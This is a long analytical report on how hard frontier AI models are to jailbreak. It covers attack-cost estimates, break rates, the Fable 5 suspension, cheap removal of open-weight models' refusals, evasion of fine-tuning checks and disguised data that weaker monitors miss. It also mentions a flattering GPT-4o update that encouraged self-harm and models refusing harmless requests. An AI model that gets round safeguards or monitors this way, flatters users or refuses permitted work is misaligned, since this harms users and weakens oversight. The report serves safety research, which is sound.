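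It probably doesn't account for the results of the two strongest models. The labellers reviewed 100 random attempts each on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, older models from the same companies, and in their final count found no successful jailbreaks.

However, Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the immediate predecessors of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real remote work. If that extra capability made Fable 5 harder to jailbreak, this test could not detect it, because both models have a perfect score.

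### Turning zero successes into a price

FAR.AI had no jailbreaks from which to calculate an average cost for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated a minimum. Suppose that a share q of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n random combinations include none of them is

(1 − q)^n

This chance is 5% when q is about 3/n, which is 0.3% for n = 1,000. If more than 0.3% of the combinations were universal jailbreaks, a search of 1,000 would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who draws combinations at random should therefore expect to try at least about 330 before finding one. FAR.AI multiplies this number by the cost of testing each combination to get its figure of about $14,200.

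The figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched as well as on how secure the models are. If 10,000 random attacks had failed instead of 1,000, the minimum would have been about ten times higher without any change to the models. The identical figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't mean that the two are equally robust, since one could cost $20,000 to break and the other $2 million.

The calculation also applies only to attackers who draw at random from the same collection of techniques. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target, because an adaptive search for every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found when they adapted attacks to published defences.

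The leaderboard shows that two developers have blocked a large family of cheap attacks that still work on two of their competitors. It can't show how well either developer's models would resist a team like the UK AI Security Institute's. Even if $14,200 were the true price, a well-funded criminal group could easily afford it.

### Break rates for newer models

The security company Gray Swan has more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which as of December 2026 covers tests of 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It reports the chance that a single attempt, of one or several messages, breaks the safeguards. The table also shows the average number of attempts before the first success, assuming attempts are independent.

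| Model | Chemical: break rate | Chemical: attempts | Biological: break rate | Biological: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 71 | 2.9% | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 43 | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 18 | 6.2% | 16 |

These rates are low, but an attacker who can keep trying would expect to succeed within a few dozen attempts. A break is also much easier than a universal jailbreak because it only has to work once. A model could therefore have a break rate of a few per cent here and no failures in FAR.AI's test.

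In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, held from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 series, Terra was the second most capable of three models, behind Sol. If the name still refers to the middle model, the most robust model in the competition was not OpenAI's most capable.

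In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, to 8.5%. The company credits new training techniques and greater investment in the model's own refusals, as opposed to the separate monitors around it. But as in the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, capability and training changed together, so these figures can't separate their effects.

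GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, yet in the FAR.AI study, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in it. The two sets of attacks were different, but the contrast suggests that much of the model's protection came from the monitoring around it.

A developer's comparison with its own older models is likely to make the new one look better than it is. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document on the model's testing and risks, OpenAI reports checking that the model resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. This check is sensible because a new model can bring back an old weakness, but resistance to old jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. The new automated searches that OpenAI also ran, using its latest attacking models, are better evidence.

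### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, one of the best-defended AI models. Anthropic had released it on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

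On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had the model identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

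Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic argues that its safeguards largely worked. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them should reach only harmless or low-risk material. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon jailbreak and all others reported by the end of June stayed within or close to this margin.

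Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. Its comparison with other models is the strongest part of its case, because anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use. The model did not behave as intended, so this was a failure of robustness, even if an attacker would have gained almost nothing from it.

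An attack success rate doesn't measure this difference. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed judging jailbreaks by how much capability they add to existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score low on added capability. A universal jailbreak that gave access to everything Mythos 5 can do would score high on both added capability and the number of harmful tasks.

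The episode also shows that developers have commercial reasons to want robust models. Anthropic's leading product was off the market for more than two weeks because of a jailbreak that was of little use to attackers. Later that month, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about cybersecurity. If governments make release depend on safeguards, a developer that can make its models robust cheaply will be able to sell them sooner.

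### Robustness that comes from refusing more

Some of the protection in these results comes from withholding some of the model's abilities from legitimate users as well as attackers. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Fable 5 is safer on these tasks mainly because the public can't use its full ability.

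Anthropic went further in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It later explained that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, when this broad block was probably still in place. In August Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), although it still barred sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI's result for biological weapons may therefore describe a stricter product than the one available a month later.

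Outside testers have begun to track such changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly gives models the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' results hardly changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% in early November.

A test that counts only successful attacks favours models that refuse more requests, since no attack would succeed against a model that refused everything. Adjusting for this is also difficult. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

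### Capability or effort?

Most of this evidence suggests that robustness depends more on effort than on capability. The UK AI Security Institute also attributes the differences it found mainly to the work and resources that companies put into building and testing their defences. Timm and colleagues link the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic began using these defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

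General capability can't explain why the same model resists jailbreaks about biology for hours but gives way much sooner on another subject. Companies have made biological weapons a priority, and some monitors cover only that subject. Another reason, according to the Institute, is that some kinds of misuse have few harmless counterparts, so a company can block them strictly without annoying many customers. Cybersecurity misuse is harder to block this way because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

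xAI's models show the same pattern over time. The expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. If a general improvement in capability had made the model more robust, the benefit should have appeared in more than one domain. It looks much more like the result of work on biology in particular.

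SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards, which comes close to changing the safeguards while holding capability fixed. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, whereas the older GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same conditions. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, so the fix took two weeks at most.

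The newer model had therefore started out worse than its predecessor, and it improved without becoming more capable. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have seen the weakness. However, the test measured whether the model refuses harmful requests, and a jailbreak may still work on a model that refuses all of them.

However, the case for effort is weakened by the fact that companies don't publish what they spend on safeguards for each model and domain. Inferring a model's share of that work from how robust it is would be circular, because effort would then explain every result by definition. The available figures, such as Anthropic's staffing and OpenAI's use of computing power, come from the two companies with the strongest results, and there is nothing comparable for the others. Those two companies also make some of the most capable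 models, so the leaderboard alone can't rule out that capability helped them.

The best sign that capability helps comes from Grok 4.6. The biology software company LatchBio tested whether models refuse disguised hazardous tasks while still completing routine biological work, and xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 performed best. LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from its own reasoning about the purpose of a task, whereas the other models relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. Grok 4.6 also lost no performance on LatchBio's other benchmarks. A model has to understand the biology to refuse in this way, so a more capable model should be able to do it better.

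This doesn't mean that xAI has caught up in general. LatchBio's test hides a hazard inside a scientific task, while FAR.AI's uses jailbreaks to force an answer. Biology was also the one domain in which Grok 4.5 had already done well. xAI must also have trained the model to use its understanding of biology in this way. The result therefore fits the idea that capability makes robustness training more effective, but it doesn't isolate that effect.

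Developers could measure the effect directly with models they already have. OpenAI often releases several models of different capability at once, and could publish each one's break rate before and after the same robustness training. Gray Swan's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are the closest available data. Astra, the flagship, is somewhat harder to break than Sol in both chemistry and biology, but only OpenAI knows how much their break rates differed before the training.

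## What happens to trained defences when anyone can change the weights?

Anyone who has a model's weights can usually train away its refusals for a few hundred dollars and keep most of its abilities. Developers can slow this down, but so far no method has held up for long under outside testing. Any robustness an open-weight model gains from refusal training therefore lasts only until someone chooses to remove it. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start looks more promising, though researchers disagree about how much protection it gives.

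### Why refusals go and abilities stay

A language model gets most of its knowledge before safety training, which changes how the model responds to certain requests without deleting what it knows about them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. The abilities only seem to be gone, and a little more fine-tuning brings them back.

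Refusals also seem to depend on a small part of the model. Canale cites studies showing that safety training often changes only the first few tokens of an answer, and that removing about 3% of a model's weights can disable its safeguards with little effect on its usefulness. Undoing this training takes much less work than teaching a model biology or programming.

Fine-tuning can even weaken refusals by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several cases in which models became less safe after training on harmless data, including one that had only practised school maths problems. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose that fine-tuning begins by moving the weights in a direction that has no effect on safety. The path then bends, and after a short time t the weights have drifted by about γt² in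 directions that do affect safety. If the damage grows with the square of that drift, it will be at least proportional to

λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴

where γ sets how fast the path bends and λ how sensitive the model's safety is to the drift. Doubling the length of a short run would then do sixteen times as much damage, so a developer who checked the model early might find almost nothing wrong. The result describes only the early part of fine-tuning.

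Deliberately removing a model's safety training has been cheap for years. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few harmful examples were enough to degrade it. Toh and Jain (2026) report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that one team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight family from Meta, for less than $200 of compute, and another did the same with the 13-billion version. Panfilov and colleagues had found Meta's early Llama models unusually hard to jailbreak for their capability, so training that had worked well against people who could only send the model messages did little against people who could change its weights.

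Removing a model's trained refusals still cost little in 2026. Independent evaluators fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model, with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours' work, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. Fine-tuning cut the model's refusal rate on a set of dangerous requests from 100% to 5%, and the model kept its core abilities. The refusal rates come from *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary of the evaluation, so they deserve some caution.

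### No monitors and no recall

The other layers of defence don't make up for the lost refusals. A developer can publish a monitoring model alongside the weights, but users can leave it off. Forkast reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, users could run the model themselves without the safeguards around the company's own service.

The developer also can't repair a model that other people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the April 2025 update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

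Companies that release open weights accept much of this. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models, write that fixes work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. Citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, they add that the original developers can no longer monitor how people use a model or trace misuse to its source.

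One person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. If removal costs R and n people use the altered model, each person's share is R/n, or 50 cents when R is $500 and n is 1,000. The altered model has no accounts to ban, and if it refuses 5% of requests, a successful request costs about c/0.95, where c is the cost of one attempt. In the earlier example of a closed model, an attempt cost 5 cents and bans raised the cost of a success to about $2,050. With the same cost per attempt, a success on the altered open model would cost a little over 5 cents, plus the user's share of R.

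Model size is still a barrier for some users. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that this risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise. That seems right for fine-tuning, but someone who only wants to use an altered model can rent the computing power by the hour.

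### Does a more capable model hold on to its safeguards?

No study appears to directly measure how the resources needed to remove safeguards change with model size. In Canale's October 2026 review of how risks change with scale, only one study of harmful fine-tuning reports a trend, and it found that larger models were easier to corrupt. The other studies he lists found that safeguards were fragile but reported no effect of size.

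The exception is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mostly harmless text that included a small share of harmful examples. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after fine-tuning. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster. If the regression uses the natural logarithm, a tenfold increase in model size added about 0.15 to the rise in the score.

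That figure may overstate how much easier it is to remove a larger model's safeguards. The score depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on whether the model refuses. If a large and a small model both stopped refusing after the same amount of fine-tuning, the large one could still score higher because it writes better answers. A model that refused more at the start also had more room to get worse. Bowen and colleagues suggest comparing harmful with harmless behaviour to test whether safety training is easier to remove from larger models or whether they just learn everything faster.

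Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, with larger models less susceptible to harmful fine-tuning than smaller ones. The effect remained after a statistical correction for singling out an unusual family. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's use of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, could be responsible. But the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to corrupt, so the larger ones may not have been especially robust.

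If larger models do learn harmful behaviour from fewer examples, the efficiency that helps a developer train them to resist attacks is just as useful to an attacker with little harmful data who wants to undo that training. The developer of a closed model decides its final round of training, but an attacker can train an open-weight model again after the developer has finished.

Removing refusals from a larger model could take fewer harmful examples but more compute. If unlearning refusals followed the exponents Canale estimated for learning to resist attacks, which nobody has tested, a model with ten times as many parameters would need about 38% as many examples and about four times as much compute. The two prices above also suggest a modest rise in cost at most, from under $200 for a Llama 2 model to under $500 for the much larger Kimi K2.5. But both prices are upper limits, and they are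 from different years and based on different methods and definitions of success.

Larger models also seem to generalise more widely from narrow training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied how fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Across models from 8 to 671 billion parameters, the severity of this effect had a correlation of 0.67 with model size, and the effect appeared consistently only above 200 billion parameters. Stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided it, but that only helps against accidental corruption, since a deliberate attacker can keep training. The experiment didn't measure how much work it takes to remove refusals, but it suggests that an attacker fine-tuning a very large model may not need to train on every kind of harmful request.

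More safety training seems to make defences somewhat more resistant to later fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) gave Llama 2 models different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned them on other data. Models that had seen more safety examples tended to stay safer. Refusals also lasted better when the safety examples had little in common with the later data, which lowered the harmfulness score by up to about 10 percentage points. A company adapting a model for its own customers could benefit from both findings. An attacker can choose different data or fine-tune for longer, so the extra safety training mostly delays them.

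None of this measures how much a model's capability adds to its robustness against someone who holds the weights. To measure that, a researcher would have to give models of several sizes the same safety training and find out how much fine-tuning it takes to make each one stop refusing harmful requests.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Developers have also tried to make harmful fine-tuning less effective. Some methods extend adversarial training from a model's inputs to its weights. During training, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the model so that the simulated attempt achieves less. Others use unlearning, which is meant to remove a dangerous ability rather than teach the model to withhold it.

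Researchers who test their own defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, according to Casper and colleagues, but when other researchers do the testing, the best methods last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step is one update to the weights and can use several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look. For instance, 500 steps at 16 examples each would use 8,000 examples. Still, ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps, and methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

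Casper and colleagues describe much the same weakness that Nasr and colleagues exploited in other published defences. Developers train against a narrow class of changes to the weights, and the model then fails against others. Training on more varied changes might help. Researchers have hardly begun to test this kind of training against other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another or compressing it.

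Even a defence that is much harder to remove might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A method that made removal a hundred times more expensive would matter a great deal if removal had cost $10,000, but much less if it had cost $10.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If safety training only hides what a model knows, a developer could try never teaching it the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the training data for some models but not for another. They then measured performance on biology questions used as a proxy for real weapons knowledge.

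The filter first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list. In the two-stage version, a small language model then classifies each flagged document as one to keep or remove. Fewer than 10% of documents reached this second stage, so filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the main model. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the total. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside the filtered subject.

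The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. They also tested circuit breaking combined with a form of adversarial training that acts on the same internal activity. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as these defences. It also survived fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking.

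Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still not very much. It took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons data would be harder to find and require expert knowledge to assemble. Nobody has worked out how much of that data an attacker would need, and a more capable model might need less.

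A filtered model can also use knowledge that somebody gives it. Filtered models did well on the biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters more as models get better at searching the web, although a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model.

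Filtering training data works only for some kinds of harm. A model needs precise facts to give useful instructions about a virus, and those facts come from a small part of the data. But it can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without having seen any particular document. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on data filtered for toxic content was not consistently harder to corrupt than an unfiltered one. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case, because knowing how to attack a system is closely tied to knowing how to defend it.

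How well filtering works on larger models is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues studied only one size and call for research on how the effect changes with scale. Casper and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more extensive filtering because they can learn from fewer examples. A filter that misses one relevant document in a hundred might be good enough for a small model but not for a large one. In that case, filtering, which is supposed to withstand weight changes better than refusals do, would become less effective as models become more capable.

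### Is the protection real?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) argues that filtering may seem to work because of how the model's weights happen to be arranged. The paper starts from the fact that two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how. Its output is a × b, so it gives the same answer with weights of 2 and 2 as with weights of 8 and 0.5. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to the size of the other, so for a small step the output changes in proportion to

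a² + b²

This is 8 for the first pair and 64.25 for the second. The second version therefore learns about eight times as fast from the same example, though nobody could tell the two apart from their outputs. Large language models contain many pairs of weights like this, and anyone who holds the weights can rescale them with very little computation.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled the models that O'Brien and colleagues published, then fine-tuned them on the biology material for 293 steps. The table shows accuracy, averaged over three runs, on the fine-tuning material and on material held back for testing.

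| Model | Accuracy on fine-tuning material | Accuracy on held-back material | Median steps to 60% on fine-tuning material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the fine-tuning material as well as the unfiltered model did. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, even though its training data included all the dangerous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for this effect, filtering may give little or no tamper resistance.

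The results support a weaker conclusion, that rescaling narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models but did not clearly close it. On the held-back material, which is a better test of whether the model has learned the subject, the filtered model was still 6 points behind after rescaling, compared with about 15 points before. With three runs, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Also, only the filtered model in this comparison had been sped up. An attacker would want to speed up both, and the gap might then widen again.

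The fine-tuning was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Rosati and colleagues say their conclusion applies to these runs and this number of steps, and that filtering can still be useful. Their main claim is that a developer can't prove a model will be slow to learn a subject by showing that it contains no information about it.

They prove this with an even simpler model. Its output is a × x, where the input x is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a set to 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², and one step of training moves a from 0 to 1, which reduces the error to zero. The released model therefore had no knowledge of the task but could learn it in one step. A language model with good general knowledge of biology could be in a similar position, although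 it would have far more to learn than one number.

The same problem affects unlearning. In another test, Rosati and colleagues removed an ability from a very small language model, which then took 280 steps to relearn it, but only 25 after rescaling. That was a single pair of runs, but it shows why the number of steps is a poor measure of tamper resistance unless the tester has looked for the fastest way to retrain the model. Without that search, a developer could report good results just by releasing weights that are slow to retrain, even though an attacker could undo the slowdown in minutes.

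### Assuming the refusals will fail

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the refusals, and estimate how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b using OpenAI's training methods.

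Refusals by gpt-oss fell to almost zero, and it kept its score on a difficult science test. OpenAI had given the model its latest safety training, so this is good evidence that a competent attacker with the weights can undo up-to-date training.

The researchers also tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In biology, they trained it to search the web and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It then beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one internal test but did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 overall. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools.

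OpenAI's internal rules define "High" capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b didn't reach it either. Wallace and colleagues also found that other open-weight models already performed about as well on most of the biology tests, and both results contributed to the decision to release the model.

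OpenAI therefore justified the release by the model's limited ability, and hardly at all by its robustness. A more capable model would have been harder to justify releasing even if it had resisted jailbreaks better. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace, and that developers will probably need new methods to keep releasing weights safely. They also warn that if each release is judged only by what it adds to existing open models, a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

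The test may have missed some of what an attacker could do. OpenAI used fairly little training data in it, and simpler tools than some other researchers have used. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker could try putting the removed documents back. Besides filtering, OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. This had no clear effect, as the model did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

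Few developers publish tests like this. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. Most developers report how often the published model refuses, which is weak evidence of how versions modified by other people will behave.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

Some closed-model developers let customers fine-tune their models online. The customer uploads training data and gets access to a modified model, but the weights stay on the developer's computers. This gives attackers some of the power they would have with open weights. Canale notes that as few as ten harmful examples once removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the developer can check the data, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw access to it.

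In 2024, Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train its models on the same mixture of harmless and harmful examples that they had used on open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also learned harmful behaviour, but OpenAI blocked the finished models after its checks detected it. Nobody can run such checks on every altered copy of an open-weight model.

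Bowen and colleagues got past OpenAI's checks by slightly changing the harmful examples, producing a version of GPT-4o that refused 4% of harmful requests, compared with 94% before the fine-tuning. One of them had the idea in a morning and carried it out the same afternoon. OpenAI may have improved its checks since then, but harmless data can also weaken refusals, so screening for harmful examples can't catch every problem.

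Capability can help the attacker here too. Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Halawi and colleagues disguised harmful training data to look meaningless to a reviewer. GPT-4 learned to understand the disguise and then give harmful answers in it, but GPT-3.5 couldn't learn it. An attacker can therefore train a more capable model in ways that a weaker monitor doesn't recognise.

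The developer of a closed model still has defences after the model's refusals are gone. It can run the same classifiers on a customer's modified model as on its own, and combine them with filtered training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing that knowledge. The ability to use supplied information is a weakness in an open-weight model because anyone can supply it, but the developer of a closed model can decide who gets the database and cut off anyone who misuses it.

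## Do stronger open-weight models give attackers an advantage that developers cannot match?

Stronger open-weight models give attackers little help against closed models that keep improving, but they often make it unnecessary to attack a closed model. An attacker can use an open model to search for jailbreaks of a closed one, or remove the open model's refusals and have it do the harmful work directly. The developer of a closed model can counter the jailbreak search by improving its own model. It can do very little about direct use, which depends mainly on how long open models take to match closed ones. Most recent estimates put that delay at three to seven months.

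### Using an open model to attack a closed one

The capability-gap formula predicts an attack's success rate from the difference between the attacker's and target's benchmark scores, both converted to log-odds. If open models trail closed ones by a constant gap on this scale, the predicted success rate stays the same however capable both become. For example, an open model that scores 0.80 should break a closed model that scores 0.85 on about 20% of harmful requests. If the open model later reaches 0.90 and the closed one 0.927, the prediction is still about 20%.

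This works only if the gap is constant in log-odds. If the closed model instead kept a lead of five percentage points, scoring 0.95 when the open model scored 0.90, predicted success would fall to 11%.

A constant delay in months is different again. Suppose that closed models gain g in log-odds each month and that open models are L months behind. The gap is then −gL, and the formula becomes

logit(success) = −0.79 − 1.73 · g · L

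If both kinds of model improve faster and the delay stays the same, the gap between them widens, which favours the developer over the attacker in this kind of attack.

The table shows predicted success in four situations, using g = 0.05 and L = 6 as illustrative values. In the last column, extra safety training lowers the formula's constant by 0.5 every six months.

| Months from now | Target keeps pace | Target never changes | Delay shrinks by a month every six months | Target keeps pace and gets extra safety training |
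|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 6 | 21% | 31% | 23% | 14% |
| 12 | 21% | 43% | 24% | 9% |
| 18 | 21% | 56% | 26% | 6% |

A shrinking delay makes surprisingly little difference here. Even if open models caught up completely, predicted attack success would rise only to 31%, the same as after six months against a target that nobody had updated. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), the expanded version of the original study, recommends retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. This advice matters most for companies that build a product on one model and then don't update it. It applies equally to businesses that run a downloaded open-weight model, because the original developer can't update their copy.

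Safety training can make a model harder to break at a given capability gap, but it hasn't always done so. Panfilov and colleagues found that Llama 3 models were harder to break than Qwen2.5 models at the same gap. But later Llama models lost the unusual robustness of the earliest ones. Some of that robustness may have come from refusing too much, since Llama 2 was known for rejecting harmless requests. The curve relating capability gap to attack success for Qwen2.5, which had looser safeguards, also predicted attack success against Google's and OpenAI's leading reasoning models of the time fairly well. This suggests that the extra safety training in those models had not yet made them much harder to break at a given gap.

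A better attack method shifts the curve in attackers' favor, and they don't need a closed model to use such a method. Panfilov and colleagues found that, with up to 25 tries per request, success hardly depended on which model judged the target's answers during the search. An attacker can therefore run the whole search on an open model and contact the closed service only to try the results.

The formula may underestimate specialised attackers, because a model trained to find jailbreaks could be much better at it than its benchmark score suggests. But in the studies that Panfilov and colleagues cite, such models often did poorly against newer targets. The Gemini tests described earlier also suggest that a few months' delay can matter more than the formula implies, because the only attacker that broke Gemini 4 Argon was Argon itself. By the time attackers can download a model as good as Argon,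 Google may well have replaced Argon.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

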